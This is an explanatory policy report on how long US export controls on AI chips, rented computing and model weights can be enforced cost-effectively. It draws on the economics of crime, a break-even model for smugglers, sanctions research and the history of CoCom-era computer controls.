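# How long export controls and limits on access to AI computing power can be enforced as costs rise

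## What is being controlled, and what does it take to keep a control working?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain users. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these and most other American controls on civilian technology with military uses. BIS reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that advanced chips help a country build better weapons and surveillance systems, partly because AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of both.

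The controls have since expanded from chip sales to rented computing power and, at least on paper, to trained AI models. Each extension widens the enforcement perimeter, which is the set of points (borders, sellers, data centres, accounts, files) that somebody must watch for a restriction to hold. A restriction's durability is how long it stays effective enough to justify the cost of maintaining it.

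### Why computing power

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and people who know how to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the input a government can most easily control. Data, algorithms and trained models are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and copies are easy to share. A chip is a physical object, so a buyer who cannot get one cannot use it.

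They point to three properties that make computing power practical to police. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which is hard to hide because it draws so much electricity. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. A handful of companies dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government can put pressure on a few firms instead of thousands.

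Sastry and colleagues list several limits to their argument. Better algorithms and hardware make a given restriction less effective. Some dangerous but narrow models need little compute. Restrictions also give the restricted country a reason to evade them or build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues also admit that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive method behind most current AI, biases their analysis towards the conclusion that compute matters.

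### How a licence requirement works

BIS's Export Administration Regulations list controlled items by technical description. A company whose product fits a description must apply for a licence before sending it to certain destinations. The policy for reviewing applications matters about as much as the licence requirement itself. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome of "case-by-case" review is open.

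Some requirements depend on the destination. The chip rules refer repeatedly to Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Macau is counted separately. Other requirements depend on the buyer. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for any company headquartered in one of those places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if the chips were going somewhere else. BIS can also put a foreign company or person on its Entity List, and exporters then need a licence to supply that party with the items the listing covers. End-use controls depend on what someone will do with an item, or for whom, wherever the item goes.

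The rules also cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country, so they still apply to a chip after its first sale. A chip designed in California and made in Taiwan may never pass through an American port. For such cases, BIS relies on its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software.

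To decide which chips are advanced enough to restrict, the rules lean on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits that hold each number in the calculation. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the headline speed. Without it the figure is 989 trillion, according to *NVIDIA H100 Specs* by the chip-rental company Spheron. So the H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

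Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from seeming more powerful just because it works with shorter numbers. The H100 performs 8-bit operations at twice the speed of 16-bit ones, about 1,979 trillion a second without sparsity, but multiplying each speed by its bit length gives almost the same total.

Export rules set TPP thresholds for single chips and for whole data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and added a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The November 2026 rule on rented computing uses a total of 12 million TPP. Dividing that by the H100's TPP gives about 760 chips; TechCrunch calculated about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips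 Abroad* (2026). Because of calculations like this, analysts quote capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100.

### Chips, rented computing and trained models

A government that wants to limit another country's AI can restrict the chips themselves, remote use of chips in someone else's data center, or finished models and their outputs. Each kind of restriction has to be checked in a different place.

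Most of the work of controlling chips happens before shipment, and the January 2026 rule shows how many parties can be involved. The exporter certifies what the chip can do and that sales to China will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples. The receiving company must establish who its own customers are (know-your-customer checks), and the application must name remote users in China and several other countries. Customs officers and BIS investigators are also involved. All of them are guarding against diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the one declared. After delivery, the chip is in a foreign building, and confirming that it is still there (location verification) is a separate job.

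When computing power is rented, no controlled object crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware, software or technology. Somebody therefore has to check the data centre's customer accounts to find out who is renting and who owns the renter. Under the November 2026 rule, the chip's seller shares this work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks and to treat missing answers as a warning sign. Customers also change, so checking them only on the day of sale is not enough.

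Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers don't release the file. Enforcing this control means monitoring the developer's own storage and staff accounts, because there is no later sale at which to check the file. Once a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, monitoring can no longer limit who has them. Even without the weights, a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Detecting that means monitoring the developer's customer accounts.

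The US government has since dropped the control on weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (1 December 2026) lists the removal among the November rule's changes.

### The American controls, step by step

As of 1 December 2026 the main steps were these:

- 7 October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets the first controls on advanced computing chips and on items for supercomputers in China.
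- 17 October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security reinforces those controls, simplifies the description of a restricted chip and extends the licence requirement to more countries.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips with the control on closed model weights; in May it announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: the government demands a licence for sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits; in July it reverses course.
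- 15 January 2026: BIS moves Nvidia's more powerful H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which carries out a December announcement by President Trump that, as JD Supra reports, attached a 25% fee to the sales.
- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect, extends licensing to large-scale renting by companies from China and other embargoed countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

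The latest rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official terminology. The chip categories are the same.

### Who pays, and for what

The most visible cost of keeping a control working is government enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to review license applications, check what exporters certify, investigate suspected diversion and watch what happens abroad. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also committed to monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion. Taxpayers fund this work, and its cost grows as the controls cover more.

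Companies bear the cost of compliance. When BIS asked for comments on the October 2022 rule, one respondent estimated that tens of millions of components, software products and other items would need marking, analysis or other handling. Another warned that small firms, unsure what the rule meant, would "over-comply" and refuse legitimate sales. These respondents had a stake in the outcome, and BIS did not accept that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, though it did rewrite the chip description to make the calculation simpler. Firms also asked for longer notice. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, so some of the burden on firms came from the need to act quickly.

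Official estimates can make compliance look nearly free. For the January 2026 rule, BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork. Those hours cover filling in and submitting forms, but not the laboratory's fees or the wages of the people who screen customers, which probably make up most of the cost.

Lost sales are a different kind of cost because they arise even if nobody cheats. They are largest when a control works well, since every chip kept from a willing buyer is a lost sale. A foreign competitor may then take the customer permanently. One company complained about this to its member of Congress in response to the 2022 rule, predicting that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace its own. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone.

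Export controls mostly strain diplomatic relations with countries that are not their target. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS gave up on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The November 2026 rule carries the same kind of risk. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, and it raises the possibility of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight say that chip designers in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories and face immediate disruption unless they already belong to the other.

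### Leaking, losing purpose and being withdrawn

People often say that a control has "failed" when they mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

A control leaks when it is still in force and still aimed at something that matters, but some of the restricted item gets through. Smuggling is the obvious cause, but lawful routes around a rule can matter just as much. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, after October 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered such renting all along, though Morrison Foerster calls that reading contestable. A government can respond to a leak with more policing or broader rules. Both cost money and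 may not be worth it, since a control that stops most of the flow may still achieve its purpose.

A control loses its purpose when obeying it no longer protects anything, which can happen without any smuggling if the restricted item becomes common. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), American officials concluded that their old measure of computer speed "no longer meets national security objectives". That measure rated off-the-shelf machines built from cheap, widely available processors as highly as the special-order machines that the government actually worried about. The officials needed a different measure, because more inspectors would not have fixed this problem.

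A government can withdraw a control that leaks badly, one that works, or one that has never been tried. The control on model weights, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, had never been tried. BIS says it never enforced the rule, so the rule's removal in November 2026 doesn't show whether a government could have kept closed weights from leaving the country.

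## When is a control still worth its cost?

A control that leaks can still be worth keeping, depending on how much harm the leaks do and how much it would cost to stop them. Economists have studied this trade-off for crime in general since the 1960s, and their models fit chip smuggling fairly well because smugglers mostly want money.

### Crime as an economic choice

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more that way than from other uses of their time and money. A government can discourage them by raising the chance of conviction or the punishment that follows. Becker then asks how far it should go, and writes society's total loss from a type of crime as:

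L = D + C + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, D is the net damage they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term, the cost of punishment, multiplies the share of offences that end in conviction (p) by the burden on each convicted offender (f) and by a factor (b) that converts this burden into a cost to society. The factor b is about zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison, because taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings.

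A government could almost eliminate the offence by pushing p close to 1, but C would rise, and beyond some point the extra spending would exceed the harm it prevented. The "optimal amount of crime", as Fleury (2019) calls it in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, is therefore usually above zero.

If offenders care only about their average result, the model implies that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine. The second policy needs fewer police, which suggests catching very few offenders and punishing them severely. Stigler (1974), replying to Becker in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), argues that penalties also have to discourage people from committing bigger crimes instead of smaller ones. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Export fines avoid this problem by rising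 with the value of the deal, but governments can't collect a huge fine from a shell company with no money.

Becker also cites studies of seven types of serious crime in the United States, including burglary and robbery, in which offenders generally responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. If chip smugglers behave the same way, hiring investigators to raise the chance of conviction would deter more smuggling than raising fines by the same proportion. But a broker arranging a $100 million order has little in common with a burglar and may respond differently.

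### The smuggler's sum

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for an amount c and can resell them in China for r times c. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch the shipment, and F the fine. If they seize the chips before delivery, the smuggler loses the goods and pays the fine. Smuggling then pays, on average, as long as:

(1 − p)(r − 1)c > p(c + F)

The left side is the profit on a successful trip multiplied by the chance of success, and the right side is the loss on a failed trip multiplied by the chance of failure.

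The legal maximum gives a value for F. According to BIS's *Penalties*, the largest administrative fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure was set in January 2025 and normally rises with inflation, but Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that agencies kept the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data. For any deal worth more than about $187,000, twice the value is larger. If the transaction's value is what the smuggler paid, c, then F = 2c and the break-even chance of seizure is (r − 1)/(r + 2).

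If investigators discover the deal only after delivery, the smuggler has already collected the money and loses only the fine, so smuggling pays while (r − 1)c > pF. With F = 2c, the break-even chance of being caught is (r − 1)/2, which is much higher.

| What happens to the smuggler | Break-even chance at r = 1.5 | Break-even chance at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure before delivery, fine of twice the value | 14% | 25% |
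| Discovery after delivery, fine of twice the value | 25% | 50% |
| Seizure before delivery, fine of four times the value | 9% | 17% |
| Discovery after delivery, fine of four times the value | 12.5% | 25% |
| Seizure before delivery, no fine that anyone can collect | 33% | 50% |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that these are realistic values of r. It puts resale prices at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and gives both prices for two cases. In one, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a ratio of about 2.1. In the other, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a ratio of about 1.3. With seizure before delivery, the break-even chances are about 26% and 8.5%. These differ widely for the same crime, and two cases are weak evidence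 of what is typical.

For comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate assumes that about a quarter of smuggled computing power comes to public attention. That share doesn't measure quite the same thing as the break-even figures, since a newspaper can expose a shipment without anyone paying a fine. But it is close enough to them that modest changes in prices or policing could determine whether a deal makes sense.

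Most discoveries also seem to come after delivery, which favours the smuggler. A court can remove this advantage by confiscating the sale proceeds as well as imposing the fine. The smuggler then loses c and pays F, as with a seizure before delivery, and the break-even chance falls back to 14% or 25%. The chips still stay in China, so late discovery can only deter future shipments.

### What the sum leaves out

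Prison is the most obvious omission. Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also bar a violator from any transaction under its rules, and other companies are then forbidden to deal with that person in the controlled goods. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* lists 65 criminal convictions and 29 denial orders in fiscal year 2025, across all kinds of exports.

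A buyer may also lose future supply, which can cost it more than a fine. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is under investigation by the Justice Department over whether some went to China. Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that his company had found no proof of smuggling but had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspectors could not check some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Suppose a company expects future lawful business worth five times the value of the smuggled shipment. At r = 2, including that loss lowers the break-even chance of seizure from 25% to about 11%. A shell company set up for one deal has no future business to lose, so the same law deters it much less.

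Other omissions favour the smuggler. The fine of twice the goods' value is a maximum. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid the full amount, $252.5 million, for illegal shipments to China, but Mondaq's *Export enforcement update huge penalty imposed for semiconductor re-exports to China* calls this uncommon in settlements. If the usual fine equalled the value of the goods, the break-even chances of seizure would be 20% and 33%.

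Many participants are also beyond the reach of American enforcement. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that vendors inside China may resell restricted chips without breaking any local law, and that Chinese universities and research institutes have bought them in publicly recorded transactions. A seller who will never pay an American fine risks only seizure, and that risk ends once the chips arrive. Foreign governments can do some of the enforcement. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people over 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, that had allegedly gone to China.

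Finally, smugglers have running costs, because they have to set up front companies, pay brokers and fool inspectors. In one American case, the defendants allegedly used dummy servers and removed labels with a hairdryer. Each intermediary also takes a cut of the mark-up, so perhaps nobody in the chain earns the full r − 1.

David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the current fines do not do enough to deter bad actors, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. A bill before the U.S. Congress (2025) would raise the fixed amount in the statute from $300,000 to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four. A House committee approved it 44–0 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853*.

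Doubling the fine would lower every break-even chance that depends on the fine, and it would cost taxpayers almost nothing. It might also make honest companies less willing to report their own mistakes, a concern Peters raised at the same hearing, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, a news report on the testimony. Investigators don't have to find violations that companies report themselves, so a larger fine that discouraged reporting would lower p while raising F.

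### The enforcer's side

A control is worth keeping as long as its yearly benefit to the government exceeds its total yearly cost. The benefit is how much larger the American lead is with the control than without it. Smuggled chips reduce that benefit, as do chips that China would have made or rented anyway. The cost includes government enforcement, company compliance, lost sales and diplomatic strain.

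Stigler complains that enforcement agencies ignore the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and argues that in economic regulation the cost of compliance is part of the cost of enforcement. BIS's own budget is therefore a poor guide to the full cost of chip controls.

Whether to keep a control and how strictly to enforce it are separate decisions. Stigler's example is the US Secret Service, which in fiscal year 1967 spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget fighting counterfeiters while the public lost about $1.7 million to fake money. The loss was presumably small because of the spending, so comparing the two amounts doesn't show whether the agency spent too much. Stigler's test is whether one more dollar of enforcement would have reduced the loss by a dollar. A chip control could clearly be worth keeping, while hiring another hundred investigators to enforce it could be worth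 less than it costs or many times more.

The same reasoning makes penalty totals hard to interpret. BIS reported $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before, according to Mondaq. Fines transfer money from companies to the government, and the total doesn't measure how many chips stayed out of China. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of it. Punishing an established American supplier may well improve the behaviour of other suppliers, but it is less likely to influence a broker in Shenzhen.

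A control can stop being worthwhile because its benefit falls, its cost rises, or both. To illustrate the combined effect, suppose a control starts with a yearly benefit of 100 and a yearly cost of 40.

- If the benefit shrinks by 20% a year and the cost stays the same, the control stops paying after about four years.
- If the cost grows by 10% a year and the benefit stays the same, it lasts between nine and ten years.
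- If both happen together, it lasts slightly less than three.

A control's benefits can fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as AI methods that need less computing, or because of the control itself. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece from December 2026, says the best argument against tighter controls is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the leading Chinese rival, a protected home market in which to improve its chips. If so, a well-enforced control gives a larger advantage now but a smaller one later. How much smaller depends on whether Huawei can make enough good chips, and on whether the Chinese government would have favoured it even with Nvidia on the market.

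In practice, nobody can reliably estimate the benefit of a control in dollars. Stigler proposed measuring the harm from mislabelled textiles by what a customer would pay to avoid being deceived. No comparable price exists for delaying a rival's military AI by a year, so two officials who agree on every cost can still disagree about whether the control is worth it.

When the benefit falls, a government rarely repeals the control straight away. Stigler points out that legislators find it much easier to adjust a policy through the enforcement budget than to rewrite the law, and that a small budget may mean the public doesn't want the law enforced. It may also mean that legislators misjudge what enforcement requires. Both explanations fit chip controls. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July 2026 that investigators had more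 cases and leads than they could handle. The administration was asking for a much larger enforcement budget at the time, which is some evidence that it wasn't quietly abandoning the controls, although it had also approved sales of more powerful chips to China.

### Does the cost of enforcement outrun the scope of a control?

Critics of export controls often claim that doubling a restriction's reach more than doubles the cost of enforcing it. If they are right, each extension is a worse bargain than the one before.

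The number of smuggling routes grows faster than the number of transit countries, which is one argument that enforcement costs do too. A smuggler who can pass goods through one or two of five transit countries has 25 possible routes. With ten countries there are 100. The November 2026 rule followed this kind of spread. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes it as a proposal to add licence requirements for five countries, to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. But inspectors watch places, so they don't need a separate team for every route through Malaysia. Doubling the number of countries may only double their work, unless each new country is less cooperative than the last.

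A stricter control makes chips scarcer in China, which should raise the resale price and attract more smugglers. Under the break-even formula, with a fine of twice the chips' value, the chance of seizure needed to make smuggling unprofitable is 14% when chips resell for 1.5 times their cost, 25% at twice the cost and 40% at three times. Deterrence is harder when smuggling is discovered only after delivery. At a resale price of three times the cost, even certain discovery only wipes out the profit, and at higher prices the fine alone cannot make smuggling unprofitable.

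This doesn't quite prove the claim. For seizures before delivery, the required chance of seizure rises more slowly than the mark-up, so costs grow faster than scope only if each additional percentage point of detection is harder to achieve than the one before. That is plausible, because investigators presumably start with the easy cases, but Becker assumes it, and chip controls haven't been enforced long enough to test it.

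Epoch AI offers some evidence that smuggling rises with stricter controls. After the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips had been smuggled in about three months. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction. But the episode was short and coincided with the arrival of a new generation of chips that buyers wanted regardless of the restriction.

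Chip smuggling may be so concentrated that a few successful investigations could stop most of it. Two cases account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. The table probably exaggerates the concentration, though, because investigators and journalists are more likely to notice large schemes.

A repeat offender's chance of being caught also grows with each shipment. If each shipment has a chance p of being detected, Stigler gives the chance of at least one detection in n shipments as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, that chance is 41% after five shipments and 65% after ten. He adds that p itself rises after each arrest because enforcers learn the offender's habits. Epoch AI observes that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, so one investigation can lead to penalties for years of trade. Smugglers can respond by making fewer, larger shipments,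 as Stigler predicted.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress that violators exploit its limited staff by diverting more goods and hiding behind increasingly complex international networks. Sellers have little financial incentive to stop them. Nvidia earns the same from a server whether it ends up in Malaysia or Shanghai, and GZERO Media reports that local salespeople, who have a reason to keep selling, often do the inspections.

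Governments can look for cheaper ways to raise the chance of catching violators, such as paying informants. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a 2026 news report, describes a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected through their information. An employee who already knows where the servers went can supply evidence that would take an investigator months to find, and the offender's fine covers the reward. Such a scheme should work best against large companies and hardly at all against a two-person brokerage.

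On balance, the claim that enforcement is not worth its cost is more convincing for small dealers than for large smuggling schemes. Stopping a handful of billion-dollar schemes seems feasible at a reasonable cost. Chasing many small dealers, each moving a few dozen chips, would be expensive and protect much less.

### The comparison with drug enforcement

Drug smuggling is the closest well-studied parallel. In *Risks and Prices*, Reuter and Kleiman (1986) argue that enforcement works like a tax, because dealers and smugglers charge more to compensate for the risk of prison, seizure and violence, and the higher price reduces consumption. They were pessimistic about federal efforts against cocaine and marijuana, which concentrated on importers and high-level dealers. Smuggling made up only a modest part of the street price, so even a large increase in smugglers' risk would barely affect what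 users paid. The street market was hard to police because it was so large.

Export controls work much like a tax on smuggled chips. A buyer who pays twice the normal price gets half as many chips for the same money, so a control that doesn't stop smuggling can still slow down a Chinese AI developer whose budget is limited.

Pessimism about drug enforcement applies less well to chips. The smuggling premium is a large part of a smuggled chip's final price, so added risk for smugglers raises what buyers pay. Unlike cocaine, chips also come from lawful manufacturers, which keep serial numbers and customer records. But a chip runs for years, whereas a drug user has to buy again within days, so each shipment that gets through keeps reducing the control's benefit long after the smuggler has left the business.

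### What happens to sanctions over time

Economic sanctions have a longer record than chip controls, and much of the research on them suggests that their pressure weakens over time. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored each on how far the target met the sanctioning country's demands and how much the sanctions contributed, and judged about 34% to be at least partly successful. They advise governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength, because a gradual approach gives the target time to adjust.

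Long-running sanctions succeed less often, but this alone doesn't show that sanctions lose force over time. Sanctions that work tend to end once the target gives in, so the ones that last for years are more likely to be failures.

Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential Early Phase Success and Ultimate Failure of Economic Sanctions*, estimated how a loss of oil and gas income would affect Iran's economy and political system over time. They used Iranian data and a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each quantity depends on its own past values and those of the others. The simulated loss pushed Iran towards democracy, but the effect was significant only in the first two years and turned negative after six to seven, as the economy adapted. The simulation covers only one oil exporter, so the timing may not apply elsewhere.

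Other countries can also undo the pressure that sanctions put on a target. In *Busted Sanctions*, Early (2015) combines statistics on American sanctions since 1950 with case studies and finds that third countries often help the target withstand them, some through aid and others through profitable trade. America's allies and partners are often among the traders, and one of his main examples is Dubai's role as a trading hub for Iran.

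Early's finding applies most easily to chips, since Southeast Asian intermediaries have had similar commercial reasons to serve Chinese customers. China's efforts to build its own chip industry also resemble the adjustment that Dizaji and van Bergeijk describe. The success rates of sanctions don't apply to chip controls, because most sanctions are meant to make a government change its behaviour and fail if it refuses. Chip controls are meant to deny a capability, so they can work for years without any concession from Beijing. A country under a trade embargo can also usually find another seller of machinery or fuel, while very few companies can make the most advanced chips. As long as that remains true, it should slow China's adjustment.

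## What happened to earlier controls on computers and encryption?

The United States has restricted powerful computers and encryption software for decades, long enough to show how well such controls hold up. These restrictions are a closer guide to chip controls than sanctions are, because they apply to computing technology itself. Officials loosened the computer controls because ordinary machines kept catching up with the restricted ones. Encryption was harder to contain from the start, because anyone could copy a program and competent programmers abroad could write their own.

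### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. CoCom kept a common list of restricted goods. Members reviewed each other's proposed exports, and any one member could block a sale, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999). In principle, a Soviet buyer refused by one member could not order the same machine from another.

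Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how the rules tightened and relaxed with the political climate. The Ford administration let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations later cancelled several high-end sales, partly in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

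Export controls failed first on personal computers. Factories in many countries were making them by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up controlling models such as the IBM PC-XT. It concentrated on supercomputers, almost all of which then came from the United States and Japan. The two governments had agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest models. Some buyers had to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the machine and audits of its computations.

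CoCom dissolved in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, points out that members cannot overturn each other's decisions, and that one member can make a sale that another has refused.

Many people think CoCom worked. Goodman and colleagues call its record on powerful computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used one. Soviet computers also lagged behind American ones, which supports this judgment. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful Soviet model in series production, used ten processors to reach 94 million calculations a second, while the American Cray-1, released in 1976, had a theoretical peak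 of 160 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the collapse of the Eastern bloc confirmed how poor its technology was.

The gap doesn't show how much of the delay CoCom caused. Soviet factories struggled to make good processors in quantity, and a planned economy might have fallen behind even without an embargo. Some companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and Western governments found out only after delivery.

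The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, which is sharply critical of them. That was about 3% of US defence spending at the time. The controls paid for themselves if Soviet backwardness in computing and electronics saved the Pentagon at least that much and CoCom caused a good part of that backwardness. This seems plausible for supercomputers, which had two supplier countries and a few dozen serious buyers, but it is harder to believe for the many ordinary electronics on CoCom's list.

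### What makes a computer controllable?

In 1991 the United States and Japan began defining supercomputers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) instead of naming individual models. The measure took account of the length of the numbers a machine worked with, much as TPP does for AI chips today. The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS to 1,500 by February 1994, after makers of desktop workstations had complained that the rules treated them as supercomputer companies.

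The Clinton administration wanted a better way to set the limit, and Goodman and colleagues supplied one. They argue that a limit makes sense only if important military problems need fast computers, some hostile country has the expertise to use them, and the computers have features that allow effective control. They call a computer controllable if officials and sellers can regulate its export and use "at some tolerable cost in time, effort, and money".

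Some computers are easier to control than others, and how much control is enough depends on how dangerous a diverted machine would be. A large supercomputer was fairly easy to track because the manufacturer sold it directly and helped install it, and it might need liquid cooling and a special power supply. A workstation was small and often sold through dealers and resellers, so no single company knew where it ended up. Owners could also make many workstations faster by adding processors. How easy a computer was to control also depended on how many units existed, how many companies made them and how soon a better model would replace them.

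From this, Goodman and colleagues derived a floor and a ceiling for the limit. The floor is the speed of the fastest machine that nobody can realistically control or that the target country already has. A limit below the floor burdens sellers without denying anyone computing power. The ceiling is the speed needed for the least demanding military task that requires a machine above the floor, because a higher limit would allow sales of machines fast enough for that task.

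Estimates from mid-1995 put the floor, the performance level below which export controls could not be enforced effectively, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). One group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A limit set between the floor and these levels could therefore still be useful, but not for long. The floor was expected to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, by which time exporters would be able to sell freely the computers needed for most military uses.

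The same reasoning applies equally well to AI chips. A limit can become useless because better uncontrolled hardware increases the computing power available despite the controls, or because better software reduces the computing power a given task needs. The later discussion of efficient AI covers the effect of better software.

### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

*Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 held about 50 countries that worried Washington without being under a near-total embargo, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. From January 1996, a military buyer in tier 3 needed a licence for a computer above 2,000 MTOPS and a civilian buyer for one above 7,000. The limit for civilians then rose five times in six years:

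| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 (in force from March) | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The 1999 revision raised the limit for military buyers to 6,500, and in August 2000 the government abolished the distinction between military and civilian buyers. Overall, the civilian limit grew 27-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

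Faster processors explain most of the increases. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers were about to release one rated at 6,100. They expected eight-processor computers totaling 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the new limit at 28,000. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips totaled about 190,000 MTOPS, the same as the new limit.

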